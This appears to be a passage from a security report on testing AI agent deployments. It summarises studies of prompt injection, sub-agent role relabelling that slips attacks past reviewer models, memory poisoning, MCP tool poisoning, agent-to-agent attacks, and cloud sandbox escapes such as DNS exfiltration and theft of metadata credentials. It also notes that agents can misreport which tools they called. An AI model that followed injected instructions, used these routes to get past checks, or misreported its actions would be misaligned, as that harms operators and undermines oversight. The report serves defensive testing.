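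Orca gives no success rate and sells products that address this risk, so its demonstration shows only that the route exists. But permission to edit tags is easy to overlook, and an intruder with few other permissions could use it to reach an assistant with wider access. If the retailer's assistant ever reads tags, they should be counted among its entry points.

### What a low rate says about a deployment

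Suppose a provider tells the retailer that attacks on its model succeed 0.5% of the time, while another model has a rate of 8.5% in the same test. If the test used strong attackers, this is a good reason to prefer the first model. The models' ranking in the public competition changed little as attackers made more attempts, so comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the percentages themselves.

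The retailer's risk also depends on how engineers phrase their requests. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, the fixed attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user specified everything, 63.9% when the agent had to look up details such as an amount, and 87.5% when outside content determined the action itself. Engineers will often want to ask an operations assistant to "find out what's wrong and fix it", which belongs in the last group. A benchmark made up mostly of precise requests would therefore underestimate the retailer's risk.

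Results also go out of date quickly. Of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But newer or larger models aren't always safer. Opus was the most robust of the three Claude 4.5 models in the competition, but in Shah's tests in April 2026, Opus 4.6 copied the attacker's commands more often than the smaller Sonnet 4.6. Providers have since released newer models, and the retailer can't infer their resistance from these results. It should rerun its own tickets and logs whenever the model changes, and include attacks written by someone who knows which defences are in place.

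## How is the orchestration layer tested?

Suppose an engineer asks the retailer's assistant why payments are failing, and the assistant runs a script that opens the database backups. A tester wants to know who authorized that action and which part of the system checked that authorization. Nobody authorized it, because the engineer asked only for a diagnosis and the customer who wrote the malicious ticket has no right to the backups they wanted. The model chose the action, and the harness ran the script without any check because scripts need no approval.

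Tests of the orchestration layer examine what the harness does when a model obeys instructions injected into a ticket, whereas injection benchmarks measure how often the model obeys them.

### Prompt injection as a way round authorization

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act, and they argue that prompt injection is a way to bypass authorization. In their account, authority passes from the user to the company that deploys the agent, then to the main agent, any sub-agents and finally the tool. Content also passes back up this chain, such as when a ticket tool returns a ticket to the main agent. The agent has permission to read the ticket but not to follow instructions in it, so an injection makes the agent a confused deputy that acts on those instructions with the user's authority.

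If this is right, the cleverness of the text matters much less than the agent's permissions, as in the CV example. A failure rate of a few percent may be acceptable for the quality of an answer but not for an action that nobody can undo. Surapani and colleagues therefore want an independent check between every untrusted source and every sensitive action, and they propose three rules for it:

- The harness labels each piece of text with its source, and the check asks whether that source has enough authority for the requested action. It doesn't ask whether the text looks malicious.
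- An agent that has read untrusted content needs fresh authorization before it changes anything.
- The harness tracks which parts of a tool call come from untrusted content and applies stricter limits to them.

The second rule would be awkward for the retailer because its assistant has to read tickets to answer them. The third is hard to apply once a model has read a ticket, because the ticket might influence anything the model writes afterwards. CaMeL avoids this problem by fixing the plan before the untrusted text arrives, but it completes fewer tasks as a result.

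A check can compare a recipient with a list, but some questions are also too vague for it to settle easily, such as whether reading a particular log helps to answer what the engineer asked. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits how much information an agent may combine during one task, so a series of permitted queries could still reveal something nobody agreed to disclose.

They describe six places for a check.

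| Place | What the check can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool's name and arguments | Calls that take another route |
| In the harness | The task, earlier steps and any sub-agents | Anything outside that framework |
| In a wrapper around a tool | The arguments of each call | Hidden side effects of the tool |
| In the tool server or a gateway | The operation, the resource and the access token | The user's task, and whether untrusted text prompted the call |
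| In the sandbox or operating system | Files, network connections and processes | The purpose of a permitted action |
| In the service that holds the data | The final operation | Often everyone in the chain except the holder of the credential |

A check near the data is harder to bypass than one near the model, but it has less information about the task and little about why the request was made. In the ticket attack, the script would never reach a rule in the ticket server. It would reach the storage service, but the service couldn't distinguish an attacker's script from an engineer's if both used the same role. Surapani and colleagues recommend putting checks in several of these places. A tester can then send each check a request that it should refuse and record which ones refuse.

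### Twelve attacks on four frameworks

Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, tested three libraries for building agents (LangChain, LangGraph and AutoGen) and the personal agent OpenClaw. They used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, throughout. They also kept the attacker's aims, the inputs, the tools' capabilities and the definition of success the same as far as the frameworks allowed. Each framework kept its own way of routing messages, storing state and handling permissions.

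The twelve experiments cover prompt injection (two), access to files (three), running commands (three), memory poisoning (two) and trust between agents (two). An attack counted as successful only if it had its unauthorized effect, such as opening a protected file. For the memory experiments, the table gives the share of answers that repeated the attacker's false claim.

| Attack | LangChain | LangGraph | AutoGen | OpenClaw |
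|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct or indirect injection, four wordings of each | One wording worked | One wording worked | None worked | One wording worked |
| Combining permitted tools to read a secret file | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Redirecting a file link after the permission check | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Following a path out of the permitted folder | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
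| Injecting a system command | Model obeyed, approval rule stopped it | Model resisted | Model resisted | Model resisted |
| Passing an encoded instruction to a privileged component | Partly succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Passing a malicious command from planner to executor | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Forging a delegation or an approval, with no check | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
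| Forging a delegation or an approval, with a check | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Planting a false claim in the conversation | 78.0% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 66.9% |
| Planting a false record in long-term memory | 47.6% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 45.1% |

The injection that worked presented the secret file as necessary for the user's task. Three of the four frameworks opened the file but didn't put the secret in their final answers, so a test that checked only the answers would have missed that they had opened it. AutoGen resisted the injection, but this could be chance, because Lazer and colleagues report repeated runs only for the memory experiments.

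In the command injection test, LangChain's model followed the attacker's instruction, but a rule requiring approval stopped the command. The other models didn't follow the instruction, so their results don't show whether a rule would have stopped the command. The encoded instruction only partly succeeded against LangChain because of a decoding error, not a defence. LangChain created the file the attacker wanted but garbled its name.

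That experiment shows why it isn't enough to take tools away from the component that reads untrusted text. The decoder had no tools, but its output went automatically to a second component that could create files and treated the output as instructions. The planner and executor had the same flaw. A malicious command reached the executor in every framework, and "Blocked" in that row means that a filter for that one kind of command stopped it at the last step.

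The two file-path results depend largely on the test code. In the link attack, the system checked a path and opened it later, and the attacker changed where the path led between those two steps. This kind of fault has been known for decades, and the remedy is to check at the moment of access. The folder attack failed everywhere, but Lazer and colleagues ran it with path checks or a sandbox already in place. The result shows that those protections work against this attack, but it doesn't show that developers get them by default.

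OpenClaw's 66.9% is the lowest rate for false claims in the conversation, but OpenClaw also answered only 61.3% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 87.5% to 90.7% for the other three frameworks. It may make less use of what is in its conversation, whether true or false. In the long-term memory test, no framework answered more than about a third of questions correctly without an attack, so the small differences there mean very little.

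The memory attacks also limit the authorization argument. The agent repeats a false statement without calling a forbidden tool, so checking tool calls doesn't stop the attack. For example, a false note about a past outage could lead one of the retailer's engineers to approve restarting the wrong service. To catch the mistake, the engineer would have to see where the note came from.

Lazer and colleagues decline to rank the frameworks, partly because they wrote some of the protective checks themselves. Their two experiments on trust between agents are the most informative, and compare the same attack with and without a check. In one, a project summary contained a forged request to read a protected file. The check verified whether the agent passing on the request was allowed to delegate it, and if not, removed the request and withheld the file-reading tool. In the other, an outsider claimed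 that a trusted reviewer had approved an action. The check ignored the claim and looked for a separate approval record with the correct action, file name and request number. In all four frameworks, both attacks worked without the checks and failed with them.

### AutoGen and CrewAI

*Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (Nguyen and Husain, 2025), an earlier comparison, did find a large difference between frameworks. The researchers built a fictional university's information system twice, once in AutoGen, where agents hand the whole conversation to one another, and once in CrewAI, where a central agent assigns subtasks to specialists and collects the results. They sent 13 attack prompts to each version with each of five models, for 130 cases in total. The AutoGen agents rejected 52.3% of the attacks and the CrewAI agents 30.8%.

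The results for each model make the difference look less general.

| Model | Successful attacks on AutoGen (of 13) | Successful attacks on CrewAI (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 |
| Grok 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Nova Pro | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 31 | 45 |

Grok 2 and Nova Pro account for 10 of the 14 extra successes on CrewAI. The other three models total 25 successes out of 39 on CrewAI and 21 out of 39 on the other framework. Each case was run only once, so that gap could easily be chance.

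The scoring also casts doubt on the results. Nguyen and Husain counted two attacks on CrewAI as successes although Grok 2 had invented the results, including the contents of an internal web page that didn't exist. In a third case, Grok 2 did write and run code to request data from a cloud metadata service, and the request failed only because the test machine wasn't on that cloud. Another of the 13 prompts asked for legitimate student data as a baseline check of access, but the researchers counted an answer to it as a successful attack. Seven more were meant only to make the agents reveal their instructions, their tools or the agents they worked with.

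Nguyen and Husain attribute the difference to the frameworks' design. In AutoGen, the model has to choose each handover explicitly, and the next agent sees the full conversation. In CrewAI, the central agent may pass on a summary that leaves out the warning signs. This is plausible, but they didn't test these features separately, for example by giving CrewAI's specialists the full conversation and changing nothing else. Without such a test, the 21.5-point gap is a result for two particular set-ups with five older models, and a poor reason to choose a framework.

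### When the harness relabels a stranger's text

A handover can also lose the information about who made a request. The harness gives each piece of text in the context a role. Standing instructions have the system role, the user's messages have the user role, and files, web pages and other results have the tool role. Developers train models to give more weight to system and user text than to tool text.

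He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, found that harnesses sometimes promote text to a higher role. Their ranking is

**tool < user < system**

If *P(c)* is the role of a piece of text *c* when it first enters the agent, and *P′(c)* is its role in a later request to a model, the harness has escalated the text's privilege when

**P′(c) > P(c).**

This can happen when an agent delegates work. The main agent reads a stranger's file, which has the tool role, and passes a job described there to a sub-agent. The harness starts a new conversation for the sub-agent and enters the job as a user message. Even if the sub-agent reads roles correctly, it then attributes the stranger's request to the user because the harness assigned the wrong role.

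He and colleagues tested six coding agents on 13 attack objectives, such as stealing a key, deleting a database and opening remote access to the machine. In each case, the agent was setting up a small application from a project the attacker controlled. The harmful code was in plain text, so the models could read it.

As a baseline, the researchers tried three existing attacks that left the text in the tool role, with ten attempts per method. None achieved any of the 13 objectives on Claude Code or Codex, even with full access, where the harness ran every tool call without review. Their best result on any agent was 7 of 13, on Gemini CLI. Attacking through a sub-agent achieved all 13 objectives on all six agents.

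The success rate per attempt was 100% on Codex and 31.7% on Claude Code. Even at the lower rate, ten independent attempts would rarely all fail:

**(1 − 0.317)¹⁰ ≈ 0.02**

Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the zeros in the baseline.

Three of the harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, can have a second model review each action before it runs, but this helps little if the reviewer relies on the same mislabelled history. The relabelled attacks still achieved all 13 objectives on all three harnesses. In one case, the reviewer on Codex rated the action as high risk but approved it because the history appeared to show that the user had asked for it.

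The comparison with the baseline changes the attack text as well as the label. He and colleagues adapted the text for Claude Code, which was more likely to treat direct instructions as suspicious. They also give a cleaner example, though only one. Codex refused to start a server with an obvious backdoor when the request came from a file, but a sub-agent on the same model started it when the request arrived as a user message.

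The claim that the attack doesn't rely on prompt injection is also debatable. The main agent still has to follow a stranger's suggestion to delegate, even if the suggestion looks harmless. A user who asks an agent to set up a project has arguably authorized it to run the setup script, though surely not to delete a database.

Text can also gain a more trusted role without delegation. Some harnesses let an agent save a long-term goal or schedule a task, and later send it back to the model as a user message. Attacks using this route achieved all 13 objectives in all four set-ups that He and colleagues tested. They also planted text in a sub-agent's standing instructions, which have the system role. When those instructions stated the harmful act openly, the attack worked in 55 of 117 combinations of objective and set-up, and never on Claude Code. When the instructions only referred to a separate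 script, it worked in all 117.

A tester can check for this fault with harmless text. For the retailer, the tester could put a distinctive sentence in a ticket, have the assistant save it in the incident notes, and capture the next session's requests to the model. If the sentence appears among the standing instructions, the harness has promoted a customer's text to an instruction, whether or not the model acts on it. The obvious remedy is for the harness to keep the original label on any text it copies.

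### Function calling and MCP

How a harness connects to its tools also affects what an attacker can do. With function calling, the agent's own program usually defines and runs the tools, while with MCP, separate servers do. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in 3,250 attack scenarios with seven models, using financial and healthcare tools and the default settings. Attacks succeeded 73.5% of the time against function calling and 62.59% against MCP.

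Against MCP, attacks aimed at the model, such as prompt injection, succeeded 68.28% of the time, while attacks on the surrounding software succeeded 57%. Function calling was more exposed than MCP to attacks on the software but less exposed to attacks on the model. Gasmi and colleagues explain that in function calling, the agent's reasoning and the tool's action share one program, so an attacker who tampers with a call can affect both. With MCP, the attacker may have to compromise a server, but MCP also passes more context to the model, which gives attackers more places to hide an injection.

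This is an early result on models from 2025 or earlier, when MCP was still new. The cloud provider also affected the outcome, since injection through the system prompt worked against function calling on Microsoft's Azure but not on AWS. Some attacks required the attacker to intercept traffic between the agent and its tools, which a customer who can only write tickets can't do. An 11-point difference in the average is therefore not a good enough reason for the retailer to choose one design over the other.

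Gasmi and colleagues also report that chained attacks, which pass through several parts of the system, succeeded 91% to 96% of the time. That is surprising, because their own formula multiplies the chance of each stage given the stages before it:

**chance of the whole chain = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ**

A chain can't succeed more often than any of its stages, so each stage must have worked at least 91% of the time. Either these stages were much easier than the typical attack in the study, or the model that judged the results counted incomplete chains as successes. The high rate doesn't show that adding steps makes an attack stronger.

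Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, instead found that prompts with one route of attack succeeded more often (36.5%) than prompts that combined several routes or steps (27.3%). They suggest that a longer attack gives the agent more opportunities to fail at carrying it out.

### MCP Pitfall Lab

Hao and Tan's test suite for MCP server developers covers email, document handling and cryptocurrency payments. The suite records the protocol messages and checks whether protected data reached the attacker or an unauthorized action took place. It doesn't rely on the agent's account of its own actions, because agents can leave out or misname the tools they called.

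They completed 2,579 runs with four older OpenAI models, and 31.9% of the attacks succeeded.

| Attack family | What the attacker controls | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | The description or input format of a tool | 22.6% |
| Puppet server | A malicious server that steers the agent towards another tool | 34.5% |
| Image injection | Instructions or addresses inside an image | 38.7% |

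The ranking of attacks varied between models. Images were the most effective attack on GPT-4.1-mini, at 51.7%, while puppet servers were the most effective on GPT-4.1-nano, at 40.7%. A server developer who tests only one kind of attack on one model could therefore miss the most effective one.

Hao and Tan then hardened the servers by adding lists of permitted destinations, checks on sensitive inputs and better logs, which took an average of 27 lines of code. A code scan found 29 flaws before the changes and none afterwards, but some live attacks still worked. Their success rate fell from 33.3% to 0% on the email server and from 75% to 50% on the cryptocurrency server, but rose from 8.3% to 25% on the document server. The rates fit 36 runs of each version, so the rise would be from three successes to nine and could be due to chance.

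The best evidence that hardening works comes from a small test in which an image contained the attacker's address. The original system sent its message to that address in all five runs. The hardened system still read the image and sent a message every time, but never to the attacker. The server restricted the destination, so the message couldn't reach the attacker even if the image led the model to use that address.

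Hao and Tan also propose an inventory that records what each tool can do and which controls it has. In a test, a check based on this inventory found all 12 flaws but also flagged 9 of the 12 cases without a flaw. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.727, compared with 0.667 for a check that flags everything. Agent Audit also produced many false alarms on MCP settings, so developers should treat such warnings as possible flaws to check.

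### Messages between agents

Agents can also send tasks to agents that other organisations run. Suppose the retailer lets its payment provider's agent ask the assistant about failed payments. The two agents could use A2A (Agent-to-Agent), a protocol for such requests. A2A lets the assistant confirm who sent a task, but the assistant must still decide what the sender may ask for. The salary database example raised the same problem, with an employee in place of the outside agent.

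Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, studied attacks through this channel. The sender tried to make the receiving agent install a program that would take orders directly from the attacker. Once the program was installed, the attacker would no longer need the agent's cooperation, so the agent could stop the attack only by refusing the installation.

An ordinary attack success rate doesn't show whether the model or the harness stopped a failed attack. Han therefore recorded all the traffic between agent and model at a gateway that neither the agent nor the attacker could alter. Another agent judged each run twice from these records, and a person settled any disagreement. The main experiment used three attacks, three agent programs and five commercial Chinese models, with 20 runs of each combination:

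**3 × 3 × 5 × 20 = 900**

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model started the harmful task, then stopped by itself | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model went along, but the agent program blocked the action | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The three agent programs ran the same five models but gave quite different results.

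| Agent program | Model refused | Attack succeeded | Success when the model didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 69.3% | 12.0% | 39% |
| OpenClaw | 35.0% | 24.0% | 37% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 45.0% | 83% |

The last column is the second figure divided by the share of runs without a refusal. OpenClaw's models refused less often than Claude Code's, but attacks on OpenClaw succeeded only about half as often. When the model didn't refuse at the start, OpenClaw was more likely to prevent the attack, either because the model stopped partway or because the program blocked the action. OpenClaw's developers would gain most from helping the model to recognise attacks, whereas the Claude Code set-up also needed stronger controls for attacks that the model didn't refuse. However, Claude Code doesn't support A2A, so Han had to connect it specially, and it wasn't running on Anthropic's own models.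 Its figures are therefore weak evidence about the product people normally use.

In the recorded traffic, Hermes prefixes each A2A message with a warning that the sender is untrusted, which may explain why it did so well. OpenClaw notes only that the message came through A2A, and Claude Code adds nothing. Han tested this explanation by changing the labels on agent messages, tool results and memory entries, with 20 runs per condition. Han reports that the models recognised attacks markedly better when labels marked the content as untrusted.

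These labels resemble the ones Surapani and colleagues want, but here they are input to the model, which may not follow them. Spotlighting, which relies on similar marks, failed against adaptive attackers. Han chose attacks that would produce a mix of outcomes, not the strongest ones available, so a warning label could do worse against an attacker who writes the message to overcome it.

None of the three programs limited which tasks a sender could request. Han deliberately left out such limits because they would have rejected the attacks before they reached any model. The retailer has no reason to leave them out, and could accept only questions about failed payments from the payment provider's agent. A tester could check this limit by using that agent's credentials to request a restart, which the harness should reject without calling the model.

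## How is the cloud infrastructure under an agent tested?

The harness can reject a forbidden request only if the request passes through it. In the ticket attack, the malicious script uses the execution role to open the database backups without making another tool call that the harness could check. A tester can find out what such a script could do by running one in the sandbox, without having to fool the model.

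### Assuming that the model has failed

In an assumed-compromise test, the tester assumes that an attacker controls the model and checks what the agent's identity can still reach. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) bases a security design for agents on the same assumption: "we grant the attacker the agent."

For the retailer, the test would go roughly like this:

1. Build a copy of the deployment with the same role, network settings and tools, and put fake records wherever an attacker would want to look.
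2. Run harmless code in the sandbox, as though the model had written it.
3. List what the role can read, change or start, and compare the list with what the assistant needs.
4. Try to open each fake record.
5. Try to get each record out by every available route.
6. Check which of these actions show up in the logs.

The role can read two data stores, the logs and the backups. Data could leave through a direct network connection, through a name lookup (explained below) or in a ticket reply, so the tester has to try

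**2 data stores × 3 routes out = 6 combinations.**

If the retailer closes the direct connection, four combinations remain, and two still expose the backups. If it removes the role's access to the backups, three remain, and all involve only the logs.

The test skips the step where the model might refuse, so it can't measure how likely an attack is. The result stays valid when the provider changes the model, but it goes out of date when someone edits the role or the network settings, which can happen without anyone telling the security team.

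The tester has seven things to examine.

| What to examine | What to find out about the retailer's assistant |
|---|---|
| Execution role | Which data can it read or change without needing to? |
| People with access | Who can start the assistant, run commands beside it or give it a different role? |
| Metadata service | Could a forged web request obtain the role's credentials? |
| Outbound network | Can a script connect to outside addresses or look up outside names? |
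| Stored data | Does anything from one session turn up in another? |
| Secrets | Are there passwords or keys in the code, the container image or the model's context? |
| Audit logs | Could the retailer tell which script ran and what it opened? |

Researchers have published the most about Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS service for hosting agents. Its Runtime hosts a customer's agent, its Harness is a ready-made agent loop, its Code Interpreter runs model-written code, and its Browser lets an agent use websites. Each session normally runs in a small virtual machine that AWS manages, but customers can also host agents on machines in their own account. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* explains that this changes who is responsible for what, which the tester should establish before testing anything.

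### Roles from the starter toolkit

AWS offers a starter toolkit that sets up an AgentCore agent with a few commands and can create its execution role automatically. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the permissions in that role. An agent with the role could read or alter the memory of every other AgentCore agent in the same account. It could also start those agents, run code in any code interpreter and download any container image (the packaged software from which a program runs).

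An attacker would need a hard-to-guess identifier to read another agent's memory, but Unit 42 found one in a file inside a container image that the role could download. A reviewer who checked only the memory permission might have thought the identifier was enough protection.

Another security company, BeyondTrust (2026), reported that the toolkit's documented default role also gave access to all the account's S3 storage, its DynamoDB databases and its stored secrets.

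AWS didn't dispute the finding about the roles. It told Unit 42 that the roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. The warning is correct, but a prototype, particularly one that works, can easily go into production with its original role. Testers should still look for roles that the toolkit created.

Developers also reuse roles. Several parts of AgentCore accept the same kind of role, so a developer can give the Code Interpreter a role made for another part. BeyondTrust gives the example of AgentCore's gateway, which may need to read stored secrets, while a code interpreter does not. The retailer's assistant got access to the backups through a similar shortcut.

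### People who can borrow the role

An insider may be able to use an agent's role without going through the model. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* describes a permission, InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand, that lets its holder run commands with full administrator rights inside an existing agent's virtual machine. These commands can then obtain the role's credentials. The model never receives the commands, so its instructions and guardrails cannot block them.

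An attacker without a suitable agent to target might create one. This takes more permissions, including the right to assign a role to a new resource, but it lets the attacker choose a powerful role instead of being limited to the one an existing agent already has.

The finding is consistent with AWS's warning about credentials in the virtual machine. AWS also advises granting the command permission only to people who need it. So this is a documented feature that becomes dangerous when an administrator grants the permission too widely, and a customer who can only write tickets can't use it. But an administrator could grant it by accident, because AWS's ready-made full-access policy includes it, as does any policy that allows all AgentCore actions.

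Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* similarly concluded that anyone who can use a code interpreter can in effect use its role, even if the interpreter has restricted network access. At the retailer, an engineer who can't open the backups might therefore still be able to start a code interpreter that can.

BeyondTrust recommends several remedies:

- Deny the command permission across the whole organisation, with a short list of exceptions.
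- Review who can assign roles that AgentCore accepts.
- Give code interpreters and browsers no role if they don't need to call AWS services. They then have no credentials to steal.
- Keep every remaining role narrow.

The way users log in matters too. BeyondTrust found that an agent set up to accept signed web tokens instead of AWS identities rejects the command calls. However, AWS notes that a private network endpoint's policy can restrict callers by AWS identity but can't distinguish users who log in through OAuth, a common web standard. Customers who use OAuth have to check those users elsewhere.

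A software flaw can let an attacker run commands without having permission to do so. In *A Package Name Was All It Took*, Smith (2026) reports that BeyondTrust researcher Sergio Garcia found such a flaw in AWS's Python library for AgentCore. A function for installing packages put the package's name in a command, so a specially written name could add a second command. AWS released a fix in April, Garcia found a way around it, and AWS released another in July. The retailer's scripts download libraries, so its tester should check that any copy of the AWS library is version 1.18.1 or later.

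### Name lookups from the sandbox

Before a computer connects to a website, it looks up the site's name in the Domain Name System (DNS) to get a numerical address. The query eventually reaches a server chosen by the domain's owner. If a script includes stolen data in the name it looks up, the domain's owner receives the data, even if a firewall then blocks the connection. The reply can carry instructions back to the script.

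AWS originally described Sandbox mode in AgentCore's Code Interpreter as "complete isolation with no external access," but BeyondTrust and Unit 42 both found that code in this mode could look up any domain name on the internet. BeyondTrust built a two-way channel from these lookups and used the interpreter's role to read test files from cloud storage. It also described a malicious spreadsheet that could get a model to write the necessary code, but reported no success rate.

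BeyondTrust's timeline shows that AWS changed course more than once.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the problem |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS puts a fix into production |
| 17 November 2025 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix and is working on a better one |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS decides to change the documentation instead |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
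| 15 April 2026 | AWS closes the channel |

AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected." It explained that Sandbox mode allows lookups because the interpreter needs them to reach S3 storage, and that customers who want complete isolation should choose VPC mode, which runs the interpreter in a private network they control.

AWS was right that code can't reach S3 by name without a DNS lookup, but that doesn't mean the code must also be able to look up an attacker's domain. AWS had also promised no external access, and it gave the report a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, a high score for intended behavior. Customers who believed the promise might have given their interpreters roles they wouldn't have given a program with internet access.

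AWS's later fix further weakens the company's argument. Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested the service on 26 April 2026. In Sandbox mode, code could still look up AWS names and connect to S3, but it could not look up outside names. AWS was therefore able to close the channel and keep the feature, although the earlier, withdrawn fix suggests that this took some work.

Unit 42 found that code in the sandbox could obtain a temporary address for uploading files to AWS's internal log storage. AWS gave a similar answer to this finding, calling it expected behaviour. It had a better case here, because the address allowed uploads to only one location and the account details it revealed belonged to AWS, not to a customer. Unit 42 itself describes the access as limited in scope.

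BeyondTrust added an update about the April fix to its article but left an FAQ answer saying that AWS won't fix the problem. Gebala believes the fix came before 7 April, whereas BeyondTrust dates it to 15 April. Gebala tested after both dates, so his result confirms the fix but not its date.

In its guide to the Code Interpreter, AWS now describes Sandbox mode as having "limited external network access", with S3 as the service it can reach. AWS also has an automatic check for private networking that customers can run on their accounts, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*. It marks a custom interpreter as non-compliant if it uses Public or Sandbox mode, so a retailer that picked Sandbox mode for its security would fail.

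### A retest of every network mode

Gebala ran the same code in every mode, using an account of his own.

| Network setting | Connections to outside addresses | Lookups of outside names |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sandbox | S3 only | Blocked |
| VPC with no internet route | Blocked | Allowed |
| VPC with a DNS firewall | Blocked | Blocked |

In the third row, outside lookups worked even though AWS had recommended VPC mode for complete isolation and Gebala's private network had no route to the internet. The name server that AWS supplies for such networks looks up any name by default. AWS did say in its statement that VPC mode gives customers control over lookups, but customers have to set up that control themselves. After Gebala added a firewall rule that allowed only AWS names, the outside lookups failed.

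Gebala didn't run a server to receive stolen data, so he showed that the route was open but not that data could travel along it. He also tested only one region on one day. But the test took six hours and cost $0.08, so the retailer could repeat it after every change to its network.

Even in sandbox mode, a script could copy data to an attacker's S3 storage if the role can write there, although Gebala didn't test this. The remedy is to restrict the role rather than block S3, because the customer wants that connection.

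His inventory of code interpreters was also incomplete. AWS supplies a built-in interpreter that appears in its web console but not in the list it returns to programs, so a tester who relies on a script to find interpreters would miss it.

### Forged requests to the metadata service

Code in a sandbox needs its role's credentials to read from S3, so a tester shouldn't report a script's access to them as a flaw. According to AWS, the metadata service supplies the credentials in every network mode.

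The metadata service is more of a concern in the Runtime, which hosts the agent's own program and isn't meant to run a stranger's code. That program may have a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw, which lets an outsider choose an address for the server to contact. An attacker could choose the metadata service's address and read the credentials in the reply.

The usual protection is to require a session token, which the caller must get through a separate kind of request that many SSRF flaws don't let an attacker send. Unit 42 found that the Runtime's metadata service didn't require a token. AWS has required one for all newly deployed agents since 14 February 2026.

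Older agents may still accept requests without a token. Their owners can turn on a setting, described in AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration*, that makes the service answer only requests with a token. According to Unit 42, the Code Interpreter and the Browser accept requests with or without a token by default, except in accounts that had never used these services before the change. The tester should therefore check each agent's setting rather than infer it from the date of the fix.

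Requiring a token doesn't stop a script that already runs inside the virtual machine, because the script can request one too. BeyondTrust obtained credentials from all four AgentCore services with requests that included a token. So the retailer has to rely on a role with narrow permissions to defend against the ticket attack.

### Shared storage, secrets and logs

A fresh virtual machine for each session should keep one user's files away from the next user. AWS's *Security and access controls* states that sessions in its Harness share no state or file system. But customers can attach storage that outlasts a session, and AWS warns that the machine records file permissions on that storage without enforcing them. Any code in the session, including the model's scripts, can therefore open a file that a developer has marked as private.

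An agent's memory is also stored outside the virtual machine, so starting a new machine doesn't clear it. A tester can check for leaks by saving a harmless marker in one user's session, then looking for it from another user's session and from a different agent.

AWS recommends its AgentCore Identity service, which keeps passwords and keys for outside services out of the agent's code and logs. Podala Narasimha goes further and wants the tool servers to hold all credentials and never return them in their output. An injection can't get the model to reveal a password it has never received. The tester can plant a fake key where the real ones belong and search the container image, logs and the model's context for copies.

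After an attack, the retailer would want to know which commands ran. BeyondTrust found that CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records by default who creates an agent or interpreter but not who runs commands in one. Customers can switch on more detailed records, but these show only who made a call, when and from where. The text of the command is in other logs, if it was recorded.

| AgentCore service | Can the customer see what an attacker ran? |
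|---|---|
| Runtime and Harness | Yes, in a log that AWS creates automatically |
| Code Interpreter | Only after setting up log delivery |
| Browser | No, only details such as the session's start |

More logging can itself expose credentials. When BeyondTrust turned on full logging for the Code Interpreter, the logs contained both the code it had run and the output, which included the stolen credentials. Anyone who read the log before those credentials expired could use them. The retailer's assistant has a job that includes reading logs, so the retailer should store these logs where the assistant's role can't access them.

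### Google's Vertex AI

Agent Engine hosts agents on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and hosting AI systems. Unit 42's *Double Agents* explains that, by default, an agent hosted there could use the identity of a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that its services can work in the customer's project.

The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that fetched this account's credentials from the metadata service. The credentials let them read everything in the project's Cloud Storage and download container images from private Google repositories that an ordinary customer account couldn't open. The agent's default access settings also covered Gmail and Google Drive, but the account lacked the separate permissions needed to read anyone's email or files.

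Unit 42 wrote and deployed the malicious agent itself, so this was an assumed-compromise test, not a break-in from outside. The experiment supports the claim about storage, as does the list of permissions that Unit 42 reproduces from Google's documentation. An agent that only answers questions about delivery times does not need access to every file in the project.

In response, Google documented which accounts Vertex AI uses and changed how customers deploy agents, so the original method may no longer work. It also recommends that customers replace the default account with their own, which they can restrict. Google assured the researchers that the service agent couldn't alter the images Google uses to build customers' agents. But Unit 42 doesn't report that Google reduced the default permissions, so a tester should check which account each agent uses and what that account can read.

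XM Cyber, another security company, investigated who could take over a service agent in the first place. It found two ways for a user with minimal permissions to do so, one through Agent Engine and one through Ray on Vertex AI, a service for spreading computing jobs over many machines. Google replied that the services were "working as intended." Together, XM Cyber's and Unit 42's findings suggest that a junior employee with few permissions might have been able to read all of a project's stored data.

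Google's reply resembles AWS's, and both companies can fairly say that customers are responsible for the permissions they grant. That is a good answer when an administrator has granted too many, but a much weaker one when the provider created the account, chose its permissions and assigned it by default.

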